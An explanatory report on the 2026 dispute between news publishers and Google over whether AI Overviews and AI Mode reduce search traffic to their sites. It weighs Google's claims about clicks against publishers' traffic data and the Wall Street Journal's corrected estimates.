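# Google's rebuttal to publishers who blame AI summaries for lost search traffic, 2026

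## The publishers' complaint and the Wall Street Journal report

Google has placed AI-written summaries above the ordinary results for some searches since 2024, and since 2025 it has also offered a conversational search that replies entirely with AI answers. News and magazine publishers blame the summaries for a loss of readers, because people who read the answer on Google have less reason to open the source page. In July 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that several large publishers were considering whether to cut Google off. Google replies that its AI features send billions of clicks to websites, that overall traffic is healthy, and that the studies showing large losses are flawed.

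### Pages in exchange for readers

Most publishers' old arrangement with Google rested on habit rather than a contract. A publisher let Google's crawler, the program that fetches web pages, copy its articles into Google's search index. Google showed a headline, a line or two of text and a link. Some people followed the link, and the publisher made money from their visits through advertisements or subscriptions. In *Threatening to quit Google's crawlers is just publishers' new hope*, a Digiday trade-press article from late July 2026, some of the publishers interviewed think this exchange has lost much of its value to them because AI features now keep people on Google's own pages.

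Willms, a specialist in search for newsrooms, told Columbia Journalism Review in April 2026 that publishers used to give Google their content in exchange for a place on the most valuable page on the internet, but that Google now takes the content and returns hardly any "meaningful clicks". Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of The Atlantic, said in 2025 that Google was turning from a search engine into an "answer engine", Columbia Journalism Review reported that summer.

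Much of the dispute is about how to measure traffic. Referral traffic means visits that reach a website through a link on another site, here Google. Some of it comes from Discover, Google's personalised mobile feed of articles, which is separate from search. An organic click is a click on an unpaid search result. An impression is one appearance of a site's link in the results or in an AI summary. The click-through rate is clicks divided by impressions, though some studies divide by searches instead. A zero-click search ends without a visit to any outside website. Such searches existed before AI summaries, because people could already read football scores and weather forecasts on the results page.

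Displaced clicks, the visits a site loses because Google shows an AI summary, are the hardest quantity to measure. Suppose Google shows the link to a recipe 1,000 times in a month and 50 people click. A summary then appears on the same searches and only 30 people click. The recipe has lost 20 clicks, but its owner sees only the 30 in Search Console, Google's free tool that shows site owners how their pages perform in search, and has to estimate the other 20. If the number of searches also doubles, the page gets 60 clicks, which is more than the original 50 but fewer than the 100 it would have had without the summary. Google's report of more clicks and the publisher's complaint of lost clicks can therefore both be true.

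### How Google makes a summary

"AI summaries" here refers to two Google products. AI Overviews are summaries with links that appear above the ordinary results for some searches, and AI Mode is Google's conversational search. Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*, from June 2026, puts monthly users at more than 2.5 billion for AI Overviews and more than one billion for AI Mode.

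Google says in a guide for website owners that both products use a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The same ranking systems that order the ordinary results retrieve relevant pages from the search index, and a language model then writes an answer from those pages and adds clickable links to the ones that support it. The model may also run further searches, which Google calls "query fan-out". If someone asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, for example, it may search for herbicides, ways to remove weeds without chemicals and ways to prevent them.

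Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending queries from a location in the United States between 13 March and 21 April 2026 and got an AI overview for 13.7% of them. The rate was 64.7% for questions and 9.5% for other queries. The queries came from Google Trends, which lists popular or rising searches, so the 13.7% is a poor guide to Google searches as a whole. The gap between questions and other queries probably applies more widely. It suggests that a site whose articles answer questions (how to descale a kettle, what a tariff is) faces far more overviews than a site whose readers search for it by name.

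The overview appears above the ordinary results and contains links. Google cuts long overviews short, and readers have to press "Show more" to see the rest. Google says it has recently added more links within the text and previews of the linked pages. Some overviews also include a row of news articles. Jarboe (2026), in *What Top Stories Inside AI Overviews Means For Publishers And Brands*, put the share at 15.5% of trending news queries in the United States.

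The links in a summary may not go to the sites that would otherwise have received the click. Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the domains cited in overviews were missing from the first page of ordinary results for the same query. They infer that Google uses a different mechanism to select sources for overviews than to rank ordinary results. Query fan-out could account for much of that gap by itself, since the extra searches bring in pages that rank well for related questions. Either way, a publisher can rank well in the ordinary results and still lose readers to a summary that doesn't link to it.

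The summaries also affect advertising revenue unevenly. At least half of the cited pages in the same study carried display ads, which earn nothing when readers don't visit. Google's search ads still appeared on results pages with an overview, sometimes above it.

AI Mode takes the change further by giving only an answer, with no list of results below it. Google's *AI features and your website* recommends it for complicated comparisons and for questions that might once have taken several searches. This is convenient, as Google says, but it also means that one conversation can replace several results pages, each of which could have brought a publisher a visit.

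### One crawler for search and AI answers

In July 2026, most publishers could not keep their pages out of the summaries and stay in ordinary search without some disadvantage. A single crawler, Googlebot, fetches pages for both, and both draw on the same index. Site owners control Googlebot through robots.txt, a text file that lists which pages a crawler may fetch. Google's reason for having no separate rule for summaries was that "AI is built into Search". Google also says it reuses pages it has already crawled to spare websites wasteful repeat requests.

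The controls that were generally available did the following:

- Google-Extended is an entry in robots.txt with which a site can keep its pages out of the training of future Gemini models (Gemini is Google's family of language models) and out of the material that some other Google products draw on. It is not a crawler of its own, and it does not remove a site from AI Overviews or AI Mode. Google states that it does not affect a site's place in search either.
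- The nosnippet tag removes the text that Google shows beneath a link. Google's summaries link only to pages that are eligible for such a snippet, so the tag should take a page out of them, but it also strips the page's ordinary result.
- The noindex tag takes a page out of Google's results altogether.
- A robots.txt rule against Googlebot stops Google from fetching the page for either purpose.

Press coverage sometimes confused these controls. The Next Web's *Reddit may cut Google off from its content* linked a possible loss of search ranking to the tool that blocks AI training, the one control that Google says carries no such penalty. TechSpot correctly reported that blocking training has little downside, while staying out of AI Overviews puts a site's visibility in search at risk.

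The Journal reported that publishers "generally" had to admit Google's bot for both uses if they wanted to appear in either, which leaves room for exceptions. Gizmodo's *Major Publishers Are Reportedly Considering a Drastic Step* pointed to nosnippet as a milder course than leaving the index. It is milder, but a news site that gives up its snippets has only a headline to compete for clicks against rivals that still have snippets, and it is easy to see why large publishers did not regard that as a real choice.

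Google can use one crawler and still let publishers set separate permissions for different uses. With Google-Extended, for example, Googlebot fetches a page once, and a separate entry in robots.txt determines whether Google may train on it. Google could in principle have offered a similar switch for summaries. In February 2026 it described building one as a substantial engineering challenge, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. In June, under pressure from the UK competition regulator, it began testing such a switch with a limited number of British sites, but it gave no date for the rest of the world. When the Journal's article appeared, a typical American publisher that wanted to stay out of AI summaries still had to accept damage to its ordinary search listing or leave Google.

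### What the Journal reported

The Wall Street Journal published Alexandra Bruell's article, *Google Was a Lifeline for Publishers. Now Some Are Thinking of Cutting It Off*, on 21 July 2026. Bruell named USA Today, Politico, The Economist, People Inc. and Reuters as companies reconsidering their dealings with Google, and reported that Reddit had talked about ending Google's use of its content for AI. The article included traffic estimates from the measurement firm Semrush, some of which the newspaper corrected the next day. It also included a statement from Google that its AI features "send billions of clicks to the web every week".

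None of these companies had blocked Google Search. Their threats differed considerably, though the coverage tended to obscure this. The headline of Search Engine Roundtable's *Large Publishers Strongly Considering Blocking Google Search Completely* (2026) fits two of the companies, partly fits Reuters and does not fit The Economist.

USA Today Co. came closest to a commitment. Its chief executive, Mike Reed, told the Journal that it was "time to take a stand and say enough is enough", and that the company was willing to turn off Google's access if search activity kept falling. He added that it had already been preparing to operate without revenue from Google traffic. Adweek had reported on 8 July that the company might leave Google's index within six to twelve months. Yet Zack Zerndt, its director of search product, had told Digiday earlier in the summer that the team was looking to move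 into places in the search results that other publishers were abandoning. A large company can plan for both outcomes, but this makes Reed's statement look more like a conditional threat than a plan already under way. USA Today Co. is also suing Google over its conduct in the advertising business, which gives it another reason to take a hard line in public.

Neil Vogel of People Inc., the publisher of People and Better Homes & Gardens, used the strongest words, saying that blocking Google entirely was "100% on the table". He had less to lose than before, because Google supplied 25% of the company's traffic in the first quarter of 2026, down from more than half two years earlier. Payment was also part of the complaint. Fortune (2025) reported that Vogel told a conference in September 2025 that Google refused to pay publishers for content, while other big AI companies did pay. In July, People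 Inc. was still letting Google crawl its pages. Digiday reported in August that 43% of the company's digital revenue did not depend on visits to its sites, up from 39% a year earlier, and judged that this was not quite enough for any major change in its relationship with Google.

Reuters, which earns much of its revenue by selling to other businesses, was considering a smaller step, which was to block Google's bot from its news product for the general public. Its president, Paul Bascobert, spoke of economic trade-offs between search and AI summaries. Phil Andraos, who runs its digital business, similarly told Digiday that a publisher that relies heavily on search traffic will probably see more value in letting the bot in, and that others may decide differently. By that reasoning, the companies best able to carry out the threat are those whose income depends least on readers who come from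 Google.

The evidence is thinner for Politico. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that employees had discussed limiting the access of Google's and other bots to free articles, perhaps with a wall that only registered human readers could pass, but no executive discussed the idea on the record. Politico's owner, the German group Axel Springer, tried something similar in 2014, when it restricted Google's use of its content in the hope of winning licence fees. Its referral traffic collapsed, and it gave in within two weeks.

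The Economist had considered the effects of a block, but Josh Muncke, its vice president of generative AI, said leaving Google entirely was not currently part of the discussion. "Traffic can be choppy and declining, but traffic is still traffic," Muncke told the Journal. Time was trying to earn money from the bots. It was helping advertisers place text that readers never see but that AI crawlers might pick up, in the hope that AI Overviews and chatbots would repeat it.

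Publishers who spoke anonymously to Digiday explained why few were likely to be the first to leave Google search. Many readers, including subscribers, reach a newspaper by typing its name into Google, and they would no longer find it there. Competitors would also pick up the departing publisher's search traffic.

Reddit's position is different because Google already pays it. A 2024 deal, reportedly worth $60 million a year, lets Google train its models on Reddit's posts. The deal was close to expiring, and the two companies were negotiating a renewal. According to The Next Web, Reddit's executives wanted the next deal priced by usage instead of at a flat fee. A spokesperson said only that Reddit was negotiating "just like any business should". Reddit's shares fell about 9% the day after the Journal's article. The reported threat concerned only AI use of Reddit's posts, not their appearance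 in search. Reddit also had a contract to bargain over, while an ordinary publisher had only robots.txt.

Reddit's accounts help explain its doubts about the old price. PPC Land cites a quarter in which Reddit took in $549 million from advertising and $36 million from all its data licences. Google's fee works out at $15 million a quarter, less than 3% of that advertising revenue. If AI answers kept enough people away from Reddit to cut its advertising revenue by 3%, Reddit would lose more than Google pays it.

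## What Google argued

Google has answered the publishers piecemeal since May 2025, in a blog post, podcast interviews, social-media posts, earnings calls and replies to reporters. Its executives make six claims: total clicks from Search are stable, AI features send billions of clicks, click quality has risen, some sites are losing traffic because reader habits are changing, the studies that find large losses are faulty, and publishers have controls to keep their content out of AI features. Most of these claims could be true without answering the complaint, because Google mostly talks about the web as a whole rather than visits to individual publishers' sites.

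### The statements in order

Nick Fox, the senior vice president who oversees Search, told the podcast AI Inside on 21 May 2025 that "from our point of view the web is thriving". As evidence, PPC Land reported, Fox said Google's crawlers had seen 45% more unique new pages in April 2025 than in April 2023. That is a strange measure to choose, because if visits had stayed level while the number of pages grew by 45%, the average page would have received 31% fewer visits. The remark also keeps reappearing long after he made it. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search*, credited it to the BBC in October 2026, but Fox had used the same words on the podcast fourteen months before the Journal's article.

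Liz Reid, the head of Search, made Google's fullest case in an August 2025 post, *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks*. Reid gave no figures but wrote that total organic clicks were "relatively stable" compared with the year before, that Google was sending "slightly more quality clicks", and that outside reports of dramatic declines were inaccurate. She added that Google's exchange of value with the web "remains strong".

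A month later, Google's lawyers made a statement that publishers could quote against the company. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Google got caught saying the open web is in ‘rapid decline’*, reported that Google, arguing against a break-up of its advertising business, had told a court that "the open web is already in rapid decline". A spokesperson said the company had meant "open-web display advertising". That reading fits a case about advertising, so the filing is weaker evidence of a contradiction than the headlines suggested. A decline in display advertising would still hurt news sites that depend on it.

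On Google's October 2025 earnings call, chief executive Sundar Pichai said that searches were growing and that Google sent "billions of clicks to sites every day", according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Q3 Report*. Fox returned to AI Inside that December and conceded that "for sure there are sites that are struggling". PPC Land reported that Fox also said Google works with publishers mainly by sending them clicks, with commercial deals second, and rejected a proposal for a standard licence open to all publishers. Publishers have good reason to want Google to count those clicks if clicks are the main thing they get in return for their articles.

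Google's tone had changed somewhat by June 2026. *Google accepts need for 'new value exchange' with publishers* (Brooker, 2026) covered a Google policy paper on AI governance in the United States and reported that the company was exploring new types of AI partnerships. Ten months earlier, Reid had described the existing exchange as strong.

Fox wrote on LinkedIn on 17 July 2026 that AI features alone were now sending websites billions of clicks every week. A Google spokesman repeated this figure to the Journal four days later. According to PPC Land, he added that AI features help publishers "grow their audiences" and that Google offers "clear controls" to website owners. Pichai gave the weekly figure again on 22 July, in the *Q2 2026 earnings call* (Pichai, 2026), and reported a 17% rise in revenue from Search and related products.

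Kanchwala, in *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*, reported Pichai's October 2026 claim that AI features were driving the strongest year-on-year growth in search queries in five years. In November, Reid told the podcast FOMO Sapiens that "people don't want purely AI, they want AI and the web". Schwartz (2026), in *Google Says Users Don't Just Want AI*, took that line from a longer answer about which kinds of website still attract readers.

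### Total clicks

Nobody outside Google knows what "relatively stable" means in numbers. A fall of 3% might qualify, and perhaps a fall of 8%. Pixel Envy's blog post *Google Says A.I. Search Is Just Great* complained that Google had not explained the phrase and had published a statement about data without including any data.

The starting point of the comparison also helps Google a little. Reid compared the summer of 2025 with the summer of 2024, but AI Overviews had been running in the United States since May 2024, so the earlier figure already excluded any clicks that websites lost in the first weeks. The comparison still covers part of the effect, because Google extended overviews to more countries between the two summers.

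It was also out of date by the time the Journal published its article, which included traffic estimates up to June 2026. When Google responded that July, Fox, the spokesman and Pichai all described how many clicks Google sent to websites, but not whether the number had grown or shrunk. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2026), a news item on Fox's post, noted at the time that Google claimed only to still be sending billions of clicks, not to be sending more than before.

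Google says searches are growing, but Pixel Envy noticed a problem with this claim in the August post. If people search more and the number of clicks stays level, clicks per search must have fallen. The faster searches grow, the steeper this fall is, so the growth Pichai announced in October 2026 would mean a lower click rate unless clicks had grown as well.

The rate can fall without any publisher losing a visit. If a person asks AI Mode three follow-up questions that they would never have typed into an ordinary search box, the extra searches lower the rate but take no visits from publishers. Google says that this is roughly what happens, and Pichai called the additional queries from AI Mode "incremental", meaning that people would not otherwise have made them. This suggests that Google has compared users with and without the feature, or has some other way of estimating what people would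 have done without it. The same comparison could show how many clicks websites would have received without AI features, but none of Google's statements included such a comparison.

### A flat total with a 40% loss inside it

Even a precise, up-to-date total would not answer a publisher's question. The table shows ten hypothetical sites that each got 100 clicks from Google in the first year.

| Invented site | Clicks in year 1 | Clicks in year 2 | Change |
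|---|---|---|---|
| News site A | 100 | 60 | −40% |
| News site B | 100 | 60 | −40% |
| News site C | 100 | 60 | −40% |
| News site D | 100 | 60 | −40% |
| Discussion forum | 100 | 160 | +60% |
| Video site | 100 | 150 | +50% |
| Online shop | 100 | 120 | +20% |
| Product reviews | 100 | 115 | +15% |
| Health advice | 100 | 110 | +10% |
| Encyclopaedia | 100 | 105 | +5% |
| **All ten** | **1,000** | **1,000** | **0%** |

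Google could accurately report a stable total number of clicks even if every news site accurately reported losing two in five of its own. Reid's post allows for this. Google wrote there that traffic was shifting from some sites to others, and named forums, videos and podcasts among the gainers.

The dispute over "stable" is partly not a real disagreement, because Google's claim is about total clicks and the publishers' complaint is about clicks to news sites. To answer them, Google would have to show clicks to news sites as a group, ideally split into searches with and without an AI summary. Its August post had no breakdown by type of site. Google also did not say whether the total includes visits to YouTube, which it owns, and that could matter if people are moving to video.

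### Billions of clicks a week

Search Engine Journal's *Google Puts A Number On AI Search Clicks, Without The Data* reviewed Google's earlier posts and statements and found no click figure for AI features before Fox's. It also found no baseline, denominator or method given for Fox's figure.

The word "billions" is too vague to show what share of search clicks come from AI features. If it means anything from two to nine billion, Search as a whole, at billions of clicks a day, sends between 14 and 63 billion a week, and AI features send between two and nine billion of those. The AI share could be as low as 3% or as high as 64%. Two billion clicks a week would not be very many for Google. AI Overviews has more than 2.5 billion monthly users, so that would be less than one click per user each week.

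Fox's post also leaves open whether Search's total clicks rose or fell. If Search sent 20 billion clicks a week before AI features existed (the numbers are again invented) and AI features now bring 3 billion, the change in the total depends on ordinary results. If those bring 19 billion, the total has risen by 10% to 22 billion. If they bring only 12 billion, it has fallen by a quarter to 15 billion. Fox could have written the same post in either case, because AI features send billions of clicks a week in both, and 15 billion a week is still a little over two billion a day.

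The weekly figure can also rise without any more visits to websites. When Google adds an overview to a search, some people will click a link in the overview instead of an ordinary result for the same page. Those clicks then count towards AI features, even though the publisher would have received them anyway. This will probably happen more as the products combine. Pichai said in July 2026 that Google had brought AI Overviews and AI Mode together in one experience, and Haynes (2026), in *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call*, described both as becoming one product with traditional search. If that continues, nearly every click from Google could eventually count towards AI features.

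A publisher needs to know the net effect of AI summaries, which is the clicks it gains from links in them minus the clicks it loses from its ordinary listings. *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks* (Southern, 2026) describes a site that opted out of Google's AI features to find out what they had been worth to it. The features had supplied an estimated 21% of its clicks, but its ordinary listings may have picked up some clicks after it opted out, in which case its real gain from the features had been smaller than 21%. One site's result may not hold elsewhere, but it shows why a count of clicks from AI features can overstate their benefit.

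Publishers could not make this calculation themselves when Fox posted. Google was introducing Search Console reports on how pages performed in its AI features, but they showed impressions and not clicks. According to Search Engine Roundtable, Google said it was still working out with website owners which information would help them most. That explanation is hard to believe, because clicks are an obvious thing for website owners to want. A British requirement later gave Google until 3 December 2026 to provide click data to publishers in Britain.

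Google offered one relative figure, for Preferred Sources, a setting that lets people choose news outlets they want to see more of. PPC Land reported that when Google extended the setting to AI Overviews and AI Mode in May 2026, the company cited a doubling of click-through for links that carry the label. People were presumably more likely to click on outlets they had chosen anyway. The label may still have caused part of the increase, but that would mostly help publishers that already have loyal readers.

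### Quality clicks

Google defines a quality click as one after which the user doesn't quickly click back to the search results. Google can see these returns and has a reasonable case for using them as a signal, since a page that many users leave instantly is usually a bad one. But Reid gave no time limit for "quickly" and no count of quality clicks in either year.

The definition also fits some visits badly. If a reader opens an article and closes the tab after five seconds, the visit would seem to count as a quality click because the reader hasn't clicked back to Google. A visit doesn't count if the reader finds an election date in three seconds and returns to Google satisfied. Both readers loaded a page with ads, which matters to a publisher paid by advertisers.

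Average quality can rise simply because short visits disappear. Reid's own explanation comes close to this, saying that people who ask when the next full moon is may be content with the summary, while those who do click want to go deeper. Suppose 60 of every 100 clicks to the ten invented sites were quality clicks in the first year. In the second year, the summaries answer most of the quick look-ups that used to reach the news sites, and each news site now gets 60 clicks, of which 45 are quality clicks. Its quality rate has risen from 60% to 75%, but it has lost a quarter of its quality clicks.

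If 60% of clicks to the other six sites are still quality clicks, the number of quality clicks across all ten sites rises from 600 to 636. Every part of Reid's claim is then true, since the total is stable, average quality is higher, and Google sends slightly more quality clicks than before. The four news sites, however, get fewer clicks overall and fewer quality clicks.

Google had made a different version of the claim a few weeks earlier. In Michigan Public's *Online news publishers face 'extinction-level event' from Google's AI-powered search*, an NPR report from July 2025, Google referred only to clicks on links in AI Overviews, calling them "higher quality", meaning that readers stay longer on the site. Helen Havlak, publisher of the technology news site The Verge, replied that the site's internal data had not supported this.

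Havlak's objection deserves some weight, because a publisher can measure how long visitors stay and Google had offered nothing more specific. But Havlak gave no figures either, and The Verge could not easily have isolated visits from AI overviews, because Search Console combined clicks from AI features with all other clicks at the time. A publisher could see whether its Google visitors as a group were staying longer, but the overall figure might not rise even if the few who came from overviews were unusually attentive.

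A year later, Southern (2026) reported better evidence in *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality*. An experiment compared clicks made with and without the summaries and found no measurable difference in time on site, returns to search or bounce rate (usually the share of visitors who leave after a single page). Returns to search are very close to Google's own definition of click quality, so the result counts directly against the idea that summaries filter out worthless visits. However, the experiment could have missed a small difference, and Reid claimed only a slight increase.

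Google's claim may hold up better for shops. PPC Land cited a June 2025 Semrush study that valued a visitor from AI search at 4.4 times a visitor from ordinary search, based on conversions such as purchases and sign-ups. Someone who has already compared six vacuum cleaners in a chat arrives ready to buy one. A newspaper that sells advertising has no obvious equivalent, although one that sells subscriptions might. A publisher with 40% fewer visits would need to earn two-thirds more from each remaining visit to keep its revenue the same, and neither Reid nor Fox has suggested a gain of that size for news.

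### Changing reader habits

Google argued that some sites lost traffic because their readers now want something else. In August 2025, Reid said people were increasingly clicking on forums, videos, podcasts, in-depth reviews, original posts and first-person analysis. In the November 2026 interview, Reid said a page that exists to give the time zone in Japan isn't much use any more, but someone who used to spend an hour a week on fashion blogs will still want to hear from other people. Reid also said there is less interest in "very shallow surface level reporting".

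This is plausible. Younger readers were moving to video long before AI summaries, and the Journal's corrected estimates show gains at The Guardian and the BBC but losses elsewhere, so publishers have not all been affected alike. However, Google has published no figures that separate the effect of changing habits from that of the summaries. It could do so by comparing similar searches with and without summaries. If news sites had lost just as many clicks on searches without them, changing habits, rankings or a slow news year would be the better explanation.

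The two causes, user habits and AI summaries, are also harder to separate than Google's wording implies. When someone reads the summary and no longer opens the article, the summary has changed their habit. Fox said in December 2025 that "you can't fight users," but what users click on also depends on how Google designs the page.

According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Questions AI Overview Click Studies & Says Web Is Thriving* (2025), Fox argued in May 2025 that a paragraph or two is unlikely to replace a full, well-researched article. That's probably right for people who meant to read the whole article, but many only want the main fact. A newspaper may spend three months establishing that a minister lied about a contract, and the result fits in one sentence. How easily a model can summarise a report has little to do with the report's depth or what it cost to produce, and publishers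 worry about expensive reports whose findings are short.

### Faulty outside studies

Reid dismissed the outside reports, arguing that they used flawed methods, relied on isolated examples, or counted traffic declines that began before Google introduced its AI features. Fox relied mostly on the last argument. In the December 2025 interview, Fox described a site that had reportedly blamed AI for losing perhaps more than half its traffic, although the drop came before Google announced AI Overviews.

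If the dates are as Fox described, overviews can't have caused the fall in traffic, because it came before they launched. Publishers sometimes blame AI for older problems, such as a change in Google's rankings. But Fox didn't name the site, and the timing objection doesn't apply to some of the best-known research. For example, the marketing-software company Ahrefs compared click rates in March 2024, two months before overviews launched in the United States, with those in March 2025. Fox also called the outside research "one-offs" and "cherry-picked analyses", but supported that charge with only one website.

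Google has also contested particular studies. It told NPR that the Pew Research Center's study of clicking had a flawed method, and it disputes the measure of referrals in a University of Washington study of Wikipedia, according to Southern (2026) in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic*. Each objection needs its own answer, but even if all of them succeeded, they would leave the effect of AI summaries unknown rather than show that it is small. Google holds the records of every click and could publish a better analysis than any of these studies.

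### Controls for publishers

Reid wrote in August 2025 that websites "always have control" over how their content appears in Search, and the spokesman made the same point in July 2026 when he cited "clear controls." Outsiders can check this claim without data from Google. The controls existed, so the spokesman's statement was accurate, but it did not answer the Journal's article because the control publishers had asked for was not among them.

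Google's reply improved during the autumn. By late October, the company had expanded an option that lets sites use one switch to keep their content out of both AI Overviews and AI Mode (Abu-Fadel, 2026). In *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google’s AI opt-out*, Abu-Fadel found that some publishers, including the Daily Mail, wanted to see their click data before trying it.

Even an opt-out that doesn't lower a publisher's search ranking addresses only part of the complaint. It lets a publisher keep its articles out of Google's AI summaries, which matters a lot to publishers that want to be paid for them. But Google can still write a summary from competitors' articles and show it above the publisher's link, and readers who are satisfied with the summary still have no reason to scroll down.

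## What publishers' traffic records show

Google has published no click figures for news sites, so the closest available count comes from the sites themselves. The analytics firm Chartbeat runs code on its clients' pages that records each page view and where the reader came from. Google Search referrals to hundreds of publishers fell 40% between July 2025 and July 2026, according to Chartbeat's annual playbook, as reported in *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). The decline was twice as steep as in the year before. If the same publishers lost about 20% in that earlier year, they were getting 48 referrals in July 2026 for every 100 in July 2024.

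Chartbeat's earlier counts are similar. *Navigating the New Traffic Landscape* (2026) reported that page views from Google Search fell 34% between December 2024 and December 2025, most sharply from the middle of the year. Tobitt's *Global publisher Google traffic dropped by a third in 2025* (2026) used Chartbeat data from more than 2,500 websites for the year to November. These numbers support one another less than they seem to, because they all come from one firm's clients. Still, Chartbeat is hardly trying to cause alarm, since it tells publishers in its report that "the sky isn't falling".

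It bases that reassurance on total page views, which fell only 6% between 2024 and 2025, from a weekly average of 7.64 billion to 7.19 billion. One would expect a small fall in the total even if search traffic collapsed, because most page views come from elsewhere. A site that gets a fifth of its page views from search and loses a third of those is down about 7% overall. The harm to a publisher depends on how much of its income came from those readers.

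The losses were much worse for small sites. Search traffic fell 60% at sites with 1,000 to 10,000 page views a day, 47% at medium-sized ones and 22% at those with more than 100,000. Chartbeat labels these as year-on-year changes and counts Discover as part of search.

### A smaller share of page views

Search engines supplied 12% of North American publishers' page views in the third quarter of 2026, down from 21% a year earlier. Southern warned that a lower share alone does not show that search sent fewer page views (*Search Share Fell To 12% For North American Publishers*, 2026). Suppose a site gets 210 of its 1,000 monthly page views from search. If its newsletters and app then raise the total to 1,750 while search still brings 210, search's share falls from 21% to 12%.

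For growth elsewhere to explain the whole North American fall, total page views would therefore have had to rise by 75%. But Chartbeat describes total traffic in its network as steady, according to Rijo (2026), in *Search drops to 12% of North American publisher pageviews, Chartbeat finds*. If the total is steady, a fall in search's share from 21% to 12% means 43% fewer page views from search, close to the 40% in the playbook. This check is rough because "steady" refers to the whole network, not to North America.

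Page views are also different from visits. Someone who arrives from Google and then opens two more articles gives the site one page view from search and two from what Chartbeat calls internal traffic. If readers start opening more articles per visit, search's share falls even though just as many people arrive. Internal traffic grew from about 38% of page views in 2024 to about 41% from November 2025 onward, but a rise of that size would only lower a 21% search share to 20%.

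Some readers who came from Google may also be counted under another source. Chartbeat uses the term "dark social" for traffic that arrives with no record of its source, typically from emails, messages and apps. This traffic rose from 7% of the total in 2024 to 10% in January 2026. Chartbeat takes the rise as a sign that people are sharing articles privately, but some of it could come from people who tapped a Google link in an app that didn't pass on the source. Even if all three extra points came from Google, they would make up for only a third of the nine points that search lost in North America.

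Even people who follow search for a living can confuse shares with visits. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Traffic To News Publishers Drops From 51% To 27%* (2025) presented data from NewzDash, a firm that tracks news in search, as showing that Google Search was sending "25 percentage points less traffic". NewzDash had measured web search's share of all Google traffic to news publishers between 2023 and 2025, a period in which Discover's share rose from 37% to 67.5%. Web search may well have lost readers, but the shares would be the same if it had kept them all and Discover's traffic had more than tripled.

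North America is one of nine regions, out of the ten that Chartbeat tracks, where search's share fell. It dropped from 19% to 13% in Northern Europe, for example, and from 53% to 33% in Central Asia. In Africa it rose from 41% to 46%. The African share had been 51% in early 2025, so a regional figure can move ten points in half a year and then move half of the way back.

### The Journal's estimates and their correction

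The traffic figures in the Journal's article of 21 July 2026 are weaker evidence because they come from Semrush, which estimates a site's search traffic without access to the site's own records. According to PPC Land, the Journal originally reported that Google traffic had fallen by 23% at Politico, about 25% at CNN and more than 85% at Business Insider. The next day it corrected these figures to 20%, 31% and 31%.

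The wrong chart spread quickly among search specialists. Glenn Gabe, a search consultant, shared it in a post that drew 28,000 views, and Cyrus Shepard reposted the article's full text, which drew about 8,000 views. PPC Land says both posts appeared before the correction, but its timeline lists the correction on 22 July and Shepard's post on 23 July.

The corrected article contained two sets of figures. One compares June 2026 with June 2025 and covers only users in the United States. The other is a chart in which each point is the average of the previous twelve months. A dash marks a figure that PPC Land does not give.

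| Publisher | June 2025 to June 2026 | Trailing twelve-month average |
|---|---|---|
| The Guardian | – | about +16% |
| BBC | – | +15% |
| People | – | −3.2% |
| The Wall Street Journal | – | −18% |
| Politico | −20% | – |
| Time | – | −27% |
| USA Today | −18% | −28% |
| CNN | −31% | – |
| Reuters | – | −35% |
| Business Insider | −31% | −43% |
| The Washington Post | – | −44% |

The two columns shouldn't be mixed. USA Today lost 18% on one measure and 28% on the other, and the World Cup, which began in June 2026, probably accounts for some of the gap. USA Today Co.'s coverage of the tournament drew 97 million page views, nearly 65% of them from search, an executive said on the August earnings call that Digiday's *Media Briefing* covered. That is about 63 million page views from search that had no equivalent in June 2025. The twelve-month average is the better guide to the trend because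 it dilutes an event like this, but it is slow to reflect a recent change.

Google's share of traffic at People Inc. had dropped further by August 2026, to 21%, yet Semrush estimates that People, the company's best-known title, lost almost no search traffic. The losses may have been at the company's recipe and home-advice titles, where a summary can more easily replace the page. Growth in other channels could also have lowered Google's share, or Semrush's estimate may be wrong.

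### Which publishers gained

The gains at The Guardian and the BBC are large enough to rule out a collapse in traffic across all publishers. Both are British, so if the chart counts only American users, as the June figures do, the growth is real but may have started from a fairly small base.

PPC Land also cites a study of 44 large American publishers whose combined search traffic had risen 5% since AI Overviews launched. This is the best figure in Google's favour, but most of the 44 could still have lost heavily. If one publisher had half the group's traffic and grew by 30% while the other 43 each lost 20%, the group's total would rise 5%. The real distribution was probably less extreme, but the gains did go mainly to what PPC Land calls institutional brands. PPC Land's summary also omits the study's end date, and a comparison that stopped in the summer of 2025 would miss most of the decline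 that Chartbeat recorded.

Chartbeat's figures by publisher size show the same pattern, and the firm concludes that a well-known name protects a publisher. That is plausible because someone who types a newspaper's name into Google wants that newspaper, and Google shows far fewer summaries for searches that aren't questions. But the protection is unreliable. The Washington Post and Reuters are among the best-known news organisations, yet Semrush reports that their traffic fell 44% and 35%, respectively.

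Changes in total visits also varied between sites. *NYT traffic gains 11%* (Rijo, 2026) reports that visits grew at only ten of the 50 biggest English-language news sites in October 2026, with The New York Times up 11% and the Indian site News18 down 58%. These totals include readers from every source, so they show which sites gained or lost visits but not how Google affected those changes.

Rijo (2026), in *Ziff Davis loses 37% of Google traffic*, reported in November that Ziff Davis, which owns technology, shopping and games sites, had lost 37% of its Google referrals. Its advertising and performance-marketing revenue had fallen by only 6% in the second quarter. The chief executive, Vivek Shah, credited apps, email, video and social platforms with limiting the damage. A site that sells advertising only on web pages would find such a loss of traffic harder to withstand.

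### The figures publishers used in 2025

When Liz Reid wrote in August 2025 that total clicks were stable, publishers replied mainly with a survey by Digital Content Next, an American trade association. Nineteen of its roughly 40 members, including twelve news companies, compared their Google search referrals over eight weeks in May and June with the same weeks of 2024. Digiday's *Google AI Overviews linked to 25% drop in publisher referral traffic* reported a median fall of 10% overall, 7% for news companies and 14% for the others. The 25% in the headline is the top of the range that covered most of the losses.

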